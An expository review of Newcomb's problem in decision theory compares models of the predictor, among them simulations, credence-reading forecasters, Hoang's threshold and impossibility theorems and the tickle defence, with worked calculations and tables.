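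The argument depends on what the agent would want if she were the simulation. If she would not care what happened to the real participant, she should choose as though she were real, and causal reasoning would again favor taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who is never sure she isn't the real participant. He also accepts that this uncertainty may violate the terms of Newcomb's problem, since she can no longer be confident that the boxes were filled before she chose. He holds that if the problem requires that confidence, there is no Newcomb problem with a near-perfect predictor.

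### How likely must she think it is that she is the simulation?

The argument works even if s, her credence that she is the simulation, is far below one half. One-boxing has the higher causal expected value when s × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − s) × 1,000, or when s is greater than 1/1,001.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) start from the same $499,500 and consider a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. (CDT is causal decision theory, and anthropics here means reasoning about which of several similar observers one is.) They model this predictor as tossing a fair coin. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. On heads it fills the box or leaves it empty at random, without simulating her.

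"Halfers" and "thirders" disagree about how likely she should then think it is that she is the simulation. Halfers keep the probability of tails at one half and divide it equally between the real agent and the simulation, so s is 1/4. Thirders count the deliberating agents, one on heads and two on tails, and give each the same credence, so s is 1/3. The expected payoff of one-boxing is higher than that of two-boxing by $249,250 on the first view and by about $332,667 on the second. The dispute matters in other problems, but with Newcomb's payoffs both credences are hundreds of times higher than the minimum needed to favour one-boxing.

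Cooper and colleagues also suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction that no simulation produced. If something is sure to match her choice, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself, whatever goes on inside it. Neal, by contrast, says that if a simulation had no consciousness, an agent would know she was not that simulation and should reason as she does about a predictor that uses categories.

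Their wider aim is to find when causal decision theory, combined with suitable beliefs of this kind, can recommend the policy that an agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. They show that it can if the prediction depends smoothly on how likely the agent is to choose each act. Their methods do not cover predictions that jump suddenly as those probabilities change, and they hold that for some problems with such jumps, no reasonable set of these beliefs always works. Nozick's original predictor has such a jump because it leaves the box empty if the agent randomises at all.

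Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations of the agent and goes with the majority. The agent's credence that she is real is then 1/4. If she is one of the simulations, her choice matters only when the other two disagree. Provided that the predictor does not penalise randomising, her best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983 and otherwise take both. This earns her only eight cents more on average than always taking one box, but it shows that an agent and her copies need not all make the same choice.

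### A predictor that might see the choice

Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, treats the problem as a game between the agent and a being that wants to predict correctly. The being first puts either the million or nothing in the opaque box, and the agent then chooses without seeing which. She believes that, with some probability v, the being will then learn her choice and be able to change the contents. If it can, it will make them match her choice, because otherwise its prediction would be wrong.

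The being leaves the box's original contents in place with probability 1 − v, and this possibility is worth the same to the agent whether she takes one box or both. With probability v, the being responds to her choice, so taking one box adds v × $1,000,000 to her expected payoff. Taking both adds a guaranteed $1,000. A risk-neutral agent, who cares only about the average payoff, therefore takes one box if v is at least 0.001 and both if it is lower.

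The value of v is common knowledge, so the being can do this calculation before it places anything. It fills the box if v is at least 0.001 and leaves it empty otherwise. In equilibrium, where each player's plan is the best response to the other's, the being always predicts correctly, even if v is tiny. It is a credence-reading predictor that can also run her rule. It does not need a track record or a brain scan, because it knows the one credence that matters and the rule she applies to it.

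The being can predict accurately even if it does not know v. Weber supposes that it meets agents whose values of v are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it predicts that every agent will take one box, it is right 99.9% of the time.

Perfect prediction can fail if the agent enjoys risk. Suppose she values a sum of money in proportion to its square. If she expects the box to be empty, she takes one box whenever v is above one in a million. If she expects it to be full, she takes one box only when v is above about 0.002. For values of v in between, she would take one box if she expected it to be empty and both if she expected it to be full, so neither prediction would be correct. The being could avoid this only by threatening never to put money in the box, but she would have no reason to believe the threat, since the being would rather fill the box than be wrong.

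Weber thinks the usual story leaves out the agent's belief about who moves last. But Neal's conditions, like those of most versions of the problem, rule out any change to the contents once she starts to deliberate, so v is zero and Weber's agent takes both boxes. When v is positive, her choice may cause the million to be there, and a causal decision theorist would agree that this is a reason to take one box. Weber's result therefore doesn't show that a prediction made beforehand gives her such a reason.

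Causal reasoning recommends taking one box here for much the same reason as in the simulation case. The agent has some credence that her choice affects what is in the box, and a credence of about one in a thousand is enough. The threshold is 1/1,000 for Weber's agent, who is sure to collect the extra $1,000 if she takes both boxes. It is slightly lower, at 1/1,001, for an agent who might be a simulation, because she gets the extra $1,000 only if she is real.

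### Does the story fix the probabilities?

David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argued in 2011 that Newcomb's story is incomplete because it fits two different joint distributions. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of prediction and choice. On one reading, the predictor has a fixed accuracy for each choice. On the other, prediction and choice are statistically independent. If half of all people take one box, the predictor predicts one-boxing half the time, and the fixed accuracy is 0.9, the two readings give these probabilities:

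| Prediction and choice | Fixed accuracy | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts one box, she takes one | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Predicts one box, she takes both | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Predicts both, she takes one | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Predicts both, she takes both | 0.45 | 0.25 |

If the predictor's accuracy is fixed, the evidential values are those calculated earlier, which favor taking one box. If the prediction is independent of her choice, the chance of the million is one half whatever she does, so taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. One-boxers and two-boxers would be talking about different problems if one-boxers assumed fixed accuracy and two-boxers assumed independence.

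Neal replies that the second reading discards the problem's defining feature, which is that the predictor has some skill. Two-boxers do not need that reading, because they can accept that the prediction is correlated with the choice and deny that the choice causes it. Taking both boxes has the higher causal expected value under either distribution.

This is a good answer to the claim that the story leaves open which distribution to use. But in some cases an agent should use the independent distribution even when the predictor is skilled. In Neal's example, half the participants take one box with a probability of 0.8 and the other half with a probability of 0.2, each using a randomising device that nobody can predict. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time. A participant who has settled on 0.8, however, knows that it must have predicted one box, and she learns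 nothing more about the prediction from her device's outcome. Prediction and choice are therefore independent for her, though correlated for an observer who doesn't know her group. An agent is in the same position when a predictor reads her credences and has no data beyond her own, unless something else links her act to how it fills the box.

### The models compared

| Model | What it assumes about the predictor | What it predicts | Main source of error |
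|---|---|---|---|
| Better-informed forecaster (Hoang) | Shares her prior and has all her data and more | A probability that she takes one box, which she would adopt if she learned it | Its extra data may not settle her choice |
| Credence-reading predictor (Hoang) | Knows her prior and evidence | Her credences, including her act credence | Her credences do not determine her act |
| Simulating predictor | Knows her decision rule and its inputs | Her act | A wrong rule, a missing input or real chance |
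| Category predictor (Neal) | Knows her category and how often its members take one box | One box or both, with accuracies of 70.7% to 94.1% in his examples | People in the same category choose differently |
| Thought simulation (Neal) | Can copy her thoughts and surroundings closely | Her act, almost perfectly | Small differences between her and the copy |
| Possibly informed being (Weber) | Knows her rule and how likely she thinks it is to see her choice | Her act, perfectly in equilibrium | Some risk-seeking agents |
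| Fixed accuracy (Wolpert and Benford's first reading) | Is equally reliable about both choices | Her act, with the stated accuracy | The stated error rate |
| Independence (their second reading) | Has no information about her act | Nothing about her act beyond how common each choice is | Any match with her act is a coincidence |

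## When does the predictor's extra knowledge make taking one box look better?

A better-informed predictor has data about the agent's decision system that the agent lacks. The agent's choice can therefore give her evidence about the prediction, and so about what is in the opaque box. Hoang worked out how much more the predictor has to know before this evidence gives one-boxing the higher evidential expected value.

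### Hoang's threshold

In Hoang's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds a small prize, r. The predictor flips a biased coin and, with probability ω, puts a large prize, R, in the opaque box. (R stood for the predictor's accuracy earlier, but here it is a sum of money.) The agent knows this rule and believes that the predictor is a better-informed forecaster.

She doesn't know ω, but two numbers are enough to describe her beliefs about it. The first is p, her credence that she will take one box, which equals the average of the forecasts she considers possible. We need p to be strictly between 0 and 1, because otherwise one of the conditional probabilities below would be undefined. The second is σ², the variance of the forecast, which is the average squared distance between ω and p.

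1. If she learned the forecast, she would adopt it as her own credence. So, given ω, the probability that she takes one box is ω. The probability that the box is full is also ω, and the coin has no other connection with her choice. The probability of both together is therefore ω × ω.
2. Averaging over the possible forecasts gives P(one box and full) = E[ω²]. The variance σ² equals E[ω²] − p², so this is p² + σ².
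3. Dividing by p gives P(full given one box) = p + σ²/p.
4. In the same way, P(both boxes and full) = E[(1 − ω) × ω] = p − p² − σ². Dividing by 1 − p gives P(full given both boxes) = p − σ²/(1 − p).
5. One-boxing is therefore worth R × (p + σ²/p), and two-boxing is worth R × (p − σ²/(1 − p)) + r.
6. Subtracting the second value from the first leaves R × σ²/(p(1 − p)) − r. One-boxing is worth at least as much as two-boxing exactly when r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p)).

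This inequality is Hoang's Theorem 2. He reaches step 4 by a longer route, through Bayes' rule. (The last line of his printed proof of that step has a 1 where the first p should be, but he states the result correctly.)

Step 1 relies on the shared prior. Hoang adds that the predictor does not have to be a perfect Bayesian. One-boxing can still have the higher evidential value if the forecast remains strongly correlated with the agent's choice, given everything she knows.

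The denominator, p(1 − p), is the variance of her act if we score one-boxing as 1 and two-boxing as 0, so it measures her uncertainty about what she will do. It also equals σ² + E[ω(1 − ω)], where the second term is the uncertainty she expects the predictor to still have. The ratio in the theorem is therefore the share of her uncertainty that she expects the predictor's extra data to remove.

Hoang treats this ratio as a comparison of two variances, but it is also the correlation between the agent's act and the box being full. If taking one box counts as 1 and taking both as 0, and a full box counts as 1 and an empty box as 0, then the act and the box each equal 1 with probability p and have variance p(1 − p). The probability that both equal 1 is p² + σ², so their covariance is p² + σ² − p² = σ². Dividing this by the product of their standard deviations gives a correlation of σ²/(p(1 − p)).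 With Newcomb's prizes, r/R is 0.001, so evidential reasoning favors one box when the correlation exceeds 0.001.

### How much more does the predictor have to know?

Hoang gives no numerical examples of his theorem, so the ones here are new. Where a row of this table lists two forecasts, the agent thinks they are equally likely.

| Forecasts she considers possible | p | Correlation | Value of one box | Value of both |
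|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0.5 | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.49 or 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.0004 | $500,200 | $500,800 |
| 0.48 or 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.0016 | $500,800 | $500,200 |
| 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.17 | $666,667 | $501,000 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.64 | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the forecast is 0.1 or 0.9, each possible forecast is 0.4 away from p, so σ² is 0.16. The chance that the opaque box is full is then 0.5 + 0.16/0.5, or 0.82, if she takes only that box, and 0.5 − 0.16/0.5, or 0.18, if she takes both.

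In the first row, the predictor has the agent's prior and exactly her data. Its forecast must equal her act credence, so σ² is zero and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Hoang states this as a corollary, and it holds for any p and any prizes. Even if the predictor knows her credences perfectly, she learns nothing from her choice about how its coin landed.

Very little extra knowledge is enough to reverse the result. If the agent is evenly divided, she only has to think that the predictor's data would move its forecast about 1.6 percentage points up or down. The chance that the box's contents match her choice is then 0.5005, the accuracy at which the two values were equal in the simple version of the problem.

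Hoang also shows that giving the predictor more data can raise σ² but never lower it. The fourth row describes the better-informed forecaster in the earlier four-state example, which can tell states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4. Its forecast has a variance of 0.04, and the correlation is about 0.17. If it could also tell state 3 from state 4, the variance would be 0.16 and the correlation 0.67. If it could identify every state, the correlation would be 1. Only data that bear on her choice raise σ². Learning her shoe size, for example, would leave σ² unchanged unless people with different shoe sizes chose differently.

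The correlation tends to fall if the agent learns something that the predictor already knew. Suppose the forecast is either 0.1 or 0.9, and she receives a hint that identifies the right one 90% of the time. If the hint is "0.9", her act credence rises from 0.5 to 0.82, σ² falls from 0.16 to 0.0576, and the correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.39. If she learned the forecast itself, the correlation would be zero.

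Hoang also considers a predictor that is nearly always sure what the agent will do. He calls it δ-omniscient if the agent rules out every forecast between δ and 1 − δ. The predictor's remaining uncertainty, ω(1 − ω), is then at most δ(1 − δ), so the correlation is at least 1 − δ(1 − δ)/(p(1 − p)). This bound is slightly tighter than Hoang's. If δ is 0.01 and the agent is evenly divided (p = 1/2), the correlation is at least 0.96. For any p, and any prizes with R greater than r, a small enough δ makes one-boxing worth more than two-boxing.

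However, a confident forecast doesn't make taking one box look better if the agent is equally confident. Suppose she is 99% sure that she will take both boxes, and the predictor has only her data. The predictor then gives a probability of 0.01 to her taking one box. She expects $10,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, because the predictor knows nothing about her choice that she doesn't.

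When the agent and the predictor each have data the other lacks, the agent can no longer simply defer to the forecast. Hoang expects that one-boxing will still look better the more the predictor knows compared with her, but he doesn't prove this.

### Does the fill rule matter?

Theorem 2 assumes that the predictor fills the box at random, with probability ω. Nozick's predictor makes a definite prediction, so a more natural rule might be to fill the box whenever ω is at least one half. The better choice can depend on which rule the predictor uses.

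To compare them, let f(ω) be the probability that the predictor fills the box when its forecast is ω. The steps used to derive Theorem 2 then show that taking one box instead of both raises the probability of a full box by Cov(ω, f(ω))/(p(1 − p)), where Cov is the covariance. Evidential reasoning favors one box when this increase exceeds r/R. Under the coin rule, f(ω) = ω, so the covariance is σ² and the result is Theorem 2.

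| Equally likely forecasts | Coin rule: one box | Coin rule: both | Fill if ω ≥ 0.5: one box | Fill if ω ≥ 0.5: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | $820,000 | $181,000 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.49 or 0.51 | $500,200 | $500,800 | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 0.6 or 0.9 | $780,000 | $661,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the forecast is 0.6 or 0.9, a predictor that follows the threshold rule always fills the box. The agent knows this before she chooses, so her choice gives her no evidence about the contents and she does better by taking both. Under the coin rule, the same forecasts produce a correlation of 0.12, which is far more than is needed to favor taking one box. The predictor has the same extra knowledge in both cases, but under the threshold rule this knowledge does not affect what is in the box.

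The opposite happens when the forecast is 0.49 or 0.51. The coin almost hides the difference between these forecasts, but they fall on either side of the threshold, so one fills the box and the other leaves it empty. So to tell whether one-boxing has the higher evidential value, we need to know both how much the predictor knows and how it turns its forecast into a prize.

Hoang discusses the threshold rule only for an agent who has all the predictor's data. If she and the predictor share a prior, she can work out the forecast and so knows whether the box is full, which makes two-boxing worth more. Under the coin rule, she knows ω but not how the coin landed, and two-boxing is still worth more if she thinks the toss is independent of her choice. Hoang notes one exception, in which a second predictor with more data than either of them influences the toss. Her choice could then be evidence about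 the box again, because of what the second predictor knows.

### The causal theorist's reply

Two-boxing has a causal expected value r higher than one-boxing, however likely the agent thinks it is that the box is full, so σ² doesn't affect the comparison. When the forecast is 0.1 or 0.9, the causal values are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, the same as for a predictor with no extra data.

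Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that a causal theorist can accept that one-boxing is evidence of a full box and still deny that this is a reason to take one box. If the agent learned that the forecast was 0.9, she would expect $900,000 from one box and $901,000 from both. If she learned that it was 0.1, she would expect $100,000 from one and $101,000 from both. Evidential reasoning would favor taking both boxes whichever forecast she learned, but it favors taking one by $639,000 while she doesn't know the forecast. Neal retells a similar point from Nozick about a friend who can see into the back of the opaque box. The friend isn't allowed to speak, but the agent knows that the friend would advise taking both boxes whatever the friend sees.

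An evidential theorist can reply that she hasn't learned the forecast, and that her choice is evidence about what it is. But many people reject such reasoning in the smoking lesion problem. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because a lesion tends to cause both. Quitting would be evidence that she won't get cancer, but it wouldn't help prevent it. Neal knows of nobody who thinks she should quit.

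Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, obtains a threshold very like Hoang's, but with a causal effect in place of the correlation. He imagines a policymaker who could get a whole population to adopt one decision theory, for example through education, and asks which theory would earn people more on average. If everyone followed causal decision theory instead of evidential decision theory, they would all take both boxes and gain r. But the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing might also rise, by an amount he calls Δ, which would cost them Δ × R on average. Causal decision theory therefore does better when Δ is less than r/R. (This assumes that people have correct beliefs about the population's payoffs, and that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential theorists to take one box.)

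Suppose the predictor uses only age, sex and education. Changing people's decision theory would not change any of these, so Δ would be zero however strong the correlation was, and everyone would gain $1,000 by following causal decision theory. But a person's decision theory might affect her eye movements, body language or brain activity. If the predictor used these, Δ could be as high as 1, and evidential theorists would be far richer. Sjölander asks which theory it would be best for people to hold before the predictor examines them. In his model, as in the original problem, the act has no effect on the prediction, so causal reasoning still favors taking both boxes once the predictor has filled them.

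### The tickle defence

Some evidential theorists agree that Susan should smoke and argue that their theory can explain why. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", then noticing the craving already gives her evidence that she has the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so she may as well smoke, since she enjoys it.

The philosopher Ellery Eells extended this argument to Newcomb's problem. Huttegger sets out his reasoning, which goes roughly as follows.

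1. Something about the agent allows the predictor to foresee her choice, so the prediction and the choice have a common cause.
2. If she is rational, this cause influences her choice only by giving her beliefs and desires that make one act seem best.
3. She can find out what her beliefs and desires are.
4. Once she knows them, her act tells her nothing more about the common cause, or about what is in the box.
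5. The chance of a million is then the same whichever act she chooses, so evidential reasoning also favors taking both boxes.

Eells called a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires a "metatickle". Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, gave a version of the argument that does not assume a common cause. He held that an agent acts on the credences and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then her act gives her no further evidence about what is in the box.

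Eells and Jeffrey claim, in the terms of Theorem 2, that an agent who examines herself carefully enough can reduce σ² to zero. Suppose the forecast is 0.9 if she has a certain desire and 0.1 if she doesn't. When she notices whether she has it, her credence moves to 0.9 or 0.1, and she knows as much about her choice as the predictor does. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 more. Hoang's theorem is compatible with this, but he thinks people understand their own decision systems too poorly to know as much about their choices as a good predictor does.

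The second step of Eells's argument is open to doubt, because the common cause might affect which decision rule the agent uses. Two people could have the same beliefs and desires and still choose differently because one follows evidential decision theory and the other follows causal decision theory. If the predictor can tell them apart, she will not learn what it knows by inspecting her own beliefs and desires.

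Eells answered that rational people all use the same rule, so the common cause cannot affect which rule they use. Neal replies that this argument requires everyone involved to have settled on the correct decision theory, and the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that many careful people have got it wrong. For the smoking case, Arif Ahmed argues instead that the lesion also makes people smoke if they have never heard that smoking is evidence of a lesion. Evidential and causal reasoning agree about what those people should do, so the lesion must work in some way that does not depend on their decision rule.

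Neal thinks Ahmed is right about the usual version of the story, but describes another in which interviews find that smokers and non-smokers have the same beliefs and the same desire to smoke. Everyone in this version also knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but does not cause it. The lesion can then produce the correlation only by affecting how people reason from their beliefs and desires to a choice. Susan feels the same craving whether she has the lesion or not, so she learns nothing from noticing it. Her decision to smoke is the first bad news she gets. Neal admits that this story is implausible but thinks the original is not much better. He thinks she should still smoke.

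### Can thinking it over remove the correlation?

Even if the agent can inspect everything that matters, she may stop deliberating before she has done so. Brian Skyrms showed this with a model, which Huttegger describes, of an agent who keeps revising her act credence as she thinks. Skyrms assumed that her credence always moves towards the act that currently has the higher evidential value. He also assumed that the gap between the chance of a full box given one-boxing and the chance given two-boxing shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either act.

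If she starts undecided, the gap is large and she moves towards taking one box. As she becomes more confident that she will take one box, the gap shrinks. When it reaches 0.001, the two acts have the same value and her credence stops moving. If she became any more confident, the gap would fall below 0.001, taking both boxes would look better, and her credence would move back.

Suppose the gap is 3.2 × p(1 − p), which is 0.8 when she is evenly divided. She then gets stuck at about 99.97% confidence that she will take one box. She ends up certain of taking both only if her credence in one-boxing starts below about 0.03%.

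Eells replied with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide, which pushes her out of indecision and towards taking both boxes. Huttegger objects that her attitude to delay is not part of evidential decision theory, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory.

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's first assumption and replaces the second. In his model, the two conditional probabilities move towards each other as long as the agent deliberates, however confident she is about her act, and once they are equal they stay equal. She may lean towards one box at first, but the gap eventually falls below 0.001. From then on two-boxing looks better, and she ends up certain that she will take both. He sees no reason for a rational agent to stop deliberating just because the two acts look equally good, when her act could still be evidence about the box.

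This repairs the tickle defence for agents who can eventually uncover everything that links their choice to the prediction, as the model assumes they can. Huttegger says that evidential and causal decision theory can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices. Hoang's agent faces a different difficulty because, if the predictor has scanned her brain, she may deliberate indefinitely without finding out what the scan showed.

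*Metatickles and Ratificationism* further objects that even if deliberation always made the agent's act uninformative about the state of the world, it would not always lead her to the right act. Eells's conclusion follows when the right act is dominant, as two-boxing is for those who accept the causal argument, but not in every similar problem. The defence would therefore not make the two theories agree everywhere.

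### Neal's condition on private knowledge

Ahmed and Neal both think an agent who can detect the tickle does not face a genuine Newcomb problem, because evidential and causal reasoning then lead to the same choice. Neal therefore makes it a condition of Newcomb's problem that nothing the agent knows while deliberating should change her probability that the prediction is correct, given the act she chooses. If the predictor is 90% accurate, that probability must be 0.9 whether the act is taking one box or taking both.

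The condition covers things that only she knows. She may have hated her decision theory course, feel an initial inclination to take one box, or have just remembered one of Nozick's arguments. Any of these might make her think that a predictor with a good record could be wrong about her. The condition is easier to meet when the predictor is very accurate. If the predictor is wrong about 10% of people, she might suppose that she is one of them, but it is harder to believe this if the predictor is wrong about only one person in ten thousand.

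Neal calculated when the condition would hold for a predictor that sorts people into categories. It holds if the agent doesn't know her own category and has no other relevant information, even if she knows how the predictor treats every category. It fails if she knows both her category and how often the predictor expects one-boxing from people in it, because she then learns nothing more about the prediction from her choice.

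Between these extremes, she may know her category but not how often its members take one box. One of Neal's examples has two categories and a predictor that is 70% accurate. She starts by treating every rate of one-boxing as equally likely. If the categories are the same size, she should give the predictor a 0.7 chance of being right whichever act she chooses, so the condition holds exactly. If they contain 80% and 20% of the population, the chance is about 0.72 for someone in the larger category and 0.63 for someone in the smaller one.

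A participant's private knowledge can have a similar effect. Neal supposes that participants also divide into two groups that the predictor doesn't know about, based on facts such as whether they have read Nozick's paper. A participant who knows she is in a group with only 20% of people should give the same predictor about a 0.56 chance of being right.

These cases break Neal's condition, but evidential and causal reasoning still disagree in them. Let a be the chance that the prediction is right if the agent takes one box, and b the chance that it is right if she takes both. Evidential reasoning favors one box when a + b − 1 is greater than 0.001. With a and b both at 0.562, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $562,000 and two-boxing $439,000. In the most extreme of Neal's examples, the agent has strong prior opinions about her category, a is 0.769 and b is 0.287. The expected payoffs are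 then $769,000 for one-boxing and $714,000 for two-boxing. So an agent's private knowledge can substantially change how accurate she thinks the predictor is without removing the conflict between the two theories.

The conflict disappears for the randomising participants in Neal's earlier example, who take one box with probability 0.8 or 0.2. A participant who settled on 0.8 knows that the box is full, so a is 1 and b is 0, and evidential reasoning favours taking both.

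For such cases, Neal considers a weaker condition: nothing the participant knows should change her overall probability that the prediction will be right. The randomising participant meets this condition, because her probability is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which equals the predictor's overall accuracy. But a + b − 1 is zero for her, so the two theories can agree even when the weaker condition is met.

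Her choice of probability is still evidence about what is in the box, even though her randomising device's result is not. If she settles on 0.8, the box is full and her expected payoff is $1,000,200. If she settles on 0.2, the box is empty and her expected payoff is $800. By evidential reasoning, she should settle on 0.8 and then take both boxes whatever the device shows. But if she foresees that she will ignore the device, she can no longer assume that the predictor will put her in the 0.8 group.

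Neal also mentions a fill rule suggested by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If the predictor expects the agent to randomise, it puts the million in the box with the same probability that she uses for taking one box. She should then set this probability at 1 according to evidential reasoning, and at 0 according to causal reasoning. If she sets it at one half, the contents match her choice only half the time. The rule resembles Hoang's coin, but she chose this probability herself and already knows it, so she learns nothing about the box from the result of her own randomising.

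## What if the predictor reads the agent's credences and sets the rewards against them?

Under Hoang's coin rule and Aaronson's rule, the million becomes more likely as one-boxing becomes more likely. A predictor could instead put a prize wherever the agent thinks she is unlikely to look. Hoang uses such a predictor to show that an agent can be forced to assign a high probability to choosing badly by her own standards.

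### Hoang's impossibility theorem

The agent must take exactly one of n opaque boxes. She is certain that the predictor has all her data, knows her prior, and uses the following rule to place a prize worth 1. It computes her credence that she will take each box, goes through the boxes in order, and puts the prize in the first one to which she gives a credence of at most 1/n. It leaves the others empty. She isn't sure which box she will take, so she gives each one some positive credence.

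Hoang calls a decision "counterfactually bad" if another option has a higher evidential expected value. According to his Theorem 1, the agent in this problem must assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to making such a decision.

1. Her n credences add up to 1. They cannot all be above 1/n, so there is always a box that qualifies for the prize.
2. She knows the rule and her own credences, so she can do the predictor's calculation herself. She therefore knows which box holds the prize. Call it box k.
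3. Taking box k has an expected reward of 1, and taking any other box has an expected reward of 0. Every choice except box k is bad.
4. Under the rule, her credence that she will take box k is at most 1/n. Her credence that she will choose badly is therefore at least 1 − 1/n.

Suppose her credences that she will take boxes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The predictor puts the prize in the first box with a credence of at most one third, which is box 2. She knows the prize is there and is 70% sure that she will take a different box. If her credences were one third each, the prize would be in box 1 and her chance of choosing badly would be exactly two thirds, so the bound cannot be improved.

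Evidential and causal decision theory both recommend box 2, because she is certain where the prize is and conditioning on her act doesn't change that certainty. The theorem therefore applies to followers of either theory.

Hoang notes that if the agent strongly believes, but isn't certain, that the predictor knows her data and prior, the bound falls by an amount that shrinks to zero as her confidence grows. In the simplest case, the bound doesn't fall. Suppose she is 90% sure that the predictor is as described, and her doubt doesn't depend on which box she takes. Box 2 is then worth at least 0.9 and each of the others at most 0.1, so box 2 is still the only good choice.

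### Knowing a prior without sharing it

The predictor in this theorem has to know the agent's prior, but it can have a different prior of its own. Suppose that, on the same data, its prior makes it 95% sure that she will take box 2. Its rule uses her credence of 0.3, so it still puts the prize there and is 95% sure that she will win.

So the theorem limits how confident she can be of choosing well, which may differ a lot from how often she chooses well. If her decision system always takes box 2 in these circumstances, she wins every time, even though she gave herself a 70% chance of losing. She would lose 70% of the time only if her credences matched the frequencies of her choices.

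The predictor forecasts only her credences. It makes no forecast of which box she will take, and it doesn't need one.

### The missing fixed point

An agent who knows where the prize is can take it, but she can't expect to. Suppose there are two boxes, and let x be her credence that she will take box 1. The prize is in box 1 if x is at most 0.5, and otherwise in box 2. Suppose she also knows that her decision system takes the better box 99% of the time. If x is 0.5, the prize is in box 1, so x should be 0.99. But if x is 0.99, the prize is in box 2, so x should be 0.01, which would put the prize back in box 1.

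A credence that survived this reasoning would be a fixed point, a value the reasoning leaves unchanged. No such credence exists here, because every credence up to one half leads to 0.99 and every credence above one half leads to 0.01. An agent with coherent credences in this problem therefore cannot know that she reliably takes the best box. Hoang concludes that counterfactual optimisation is a property a decision algorithm may have in some problems, and cannot itself be a decision algorithm. He leaves open what we should require of a good decision algorithm.

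No fixed point exists because the predictor's rule is discontinuous. Suppose the predictor instead puts the prize in box 1 with probability 1 − x, and in box 2 otherwise.

| Her credence in box 1 | Original rule: box 1 | Original rule: box 2 | Continuous rule: box 1 | Continuous rule: box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

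The advantage of box 1 over box 2 is now (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x, which falls smoothly from 1 to −1 as x rises from 0 to 1. It is zero when x is one half. Both boxes are then worth 0.5, so she can know that she always takes a best option and still have a credence of one half in taking each box. Under the original rule, the advantage jumps from 1 to −1 and is never zero.

Any continuous rule for two boxes leaves her a consistent credence. If box 1 is still better when she is sure of taking it, she can be sure of taking it, and the same goes for box 2. If neither is true, the advantage must cross zero somewhere in between. (With more boxes, the argument needs Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria.)

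An agent can have a consistent credence without having a reason to act in line with it. The two-box problem resembles matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), rational players of that game randomise only if both acts have exactly the same value, and small random changes to the payoffs almost surely destroy the tie. A predictor that responds continuously to credences restores the tie at a different credence. If the prize were worth 1.1 in box 1 and 1 in box 2, the values would be equal at x = 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. But an agent who maximises expected value needn't take box 1 with a probability of 0.524 when the values are equal. She could take it every time, and if she knew that she would, she would no longer be at the fixed point.

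### What a private coin changes

Suppose the agent has a fair coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee, and she decides to take box 1 on heads and box 2 on tails. A predictor that simulates her can no longer tell which box she will take, but one that reads her credences only needs to know that she gives each box a credence of one half. Under the original rule, it puts the prize in box 1, so she has a one-half chance of getting it. With n boxes, a fair n-sided die would likewise give her a 1/n chance of the prize, which is the most the theorem allows her to expect.

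Once she has seen the coin, she knows something the predictor doesn't, and the theorem no longer applies to her credences. If the coin lands heads, she can be almost certain that she will take box 1, and she is right to take it. If it lands tails, she has every reason to ignore the coin and take box 1 anyway, because she knows the prize is there. But if she had foreseen that she would ignore the coin, her credence that she would take box 1 would have been above one half before the toss, and the predictor would have put the prize in box 2.

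The coin is more useful under the continuous rule. It gives her a good reason to have a credence of one half, and after the toss she isn't tempted to ignore the result because both boxes are still worth the same.

### Why Hoang exempts AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the act with the highest expected reward. Hoang's theorem does not apply to AIXI, because Hutter's framework lets the environment respond to AIXI's acts but not to its credences about how it will act. For example, the reward for taking box 1 must be the same whether AIXI gave that act a credence of 0.1 or 0.9.

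This restriction makes the expected reward linear in the agent's act probabilities. If the boxes are worth fixed amounts a and b, an agent who takes box 1 with probability x expects x × a + (1 − x) × b, so either x = 0 or x = 1 always does at least as well as any value in between. Under the continuous rule, she expects x × (1 − x) + (1 − x) × x = 2x(1 − x), which is highest when x is one half.

Hoang thinks the restriction is unrealistic. A real agent is part of the world it acts in, so something else in that world could examine it and exploit its uncertainty about itself.

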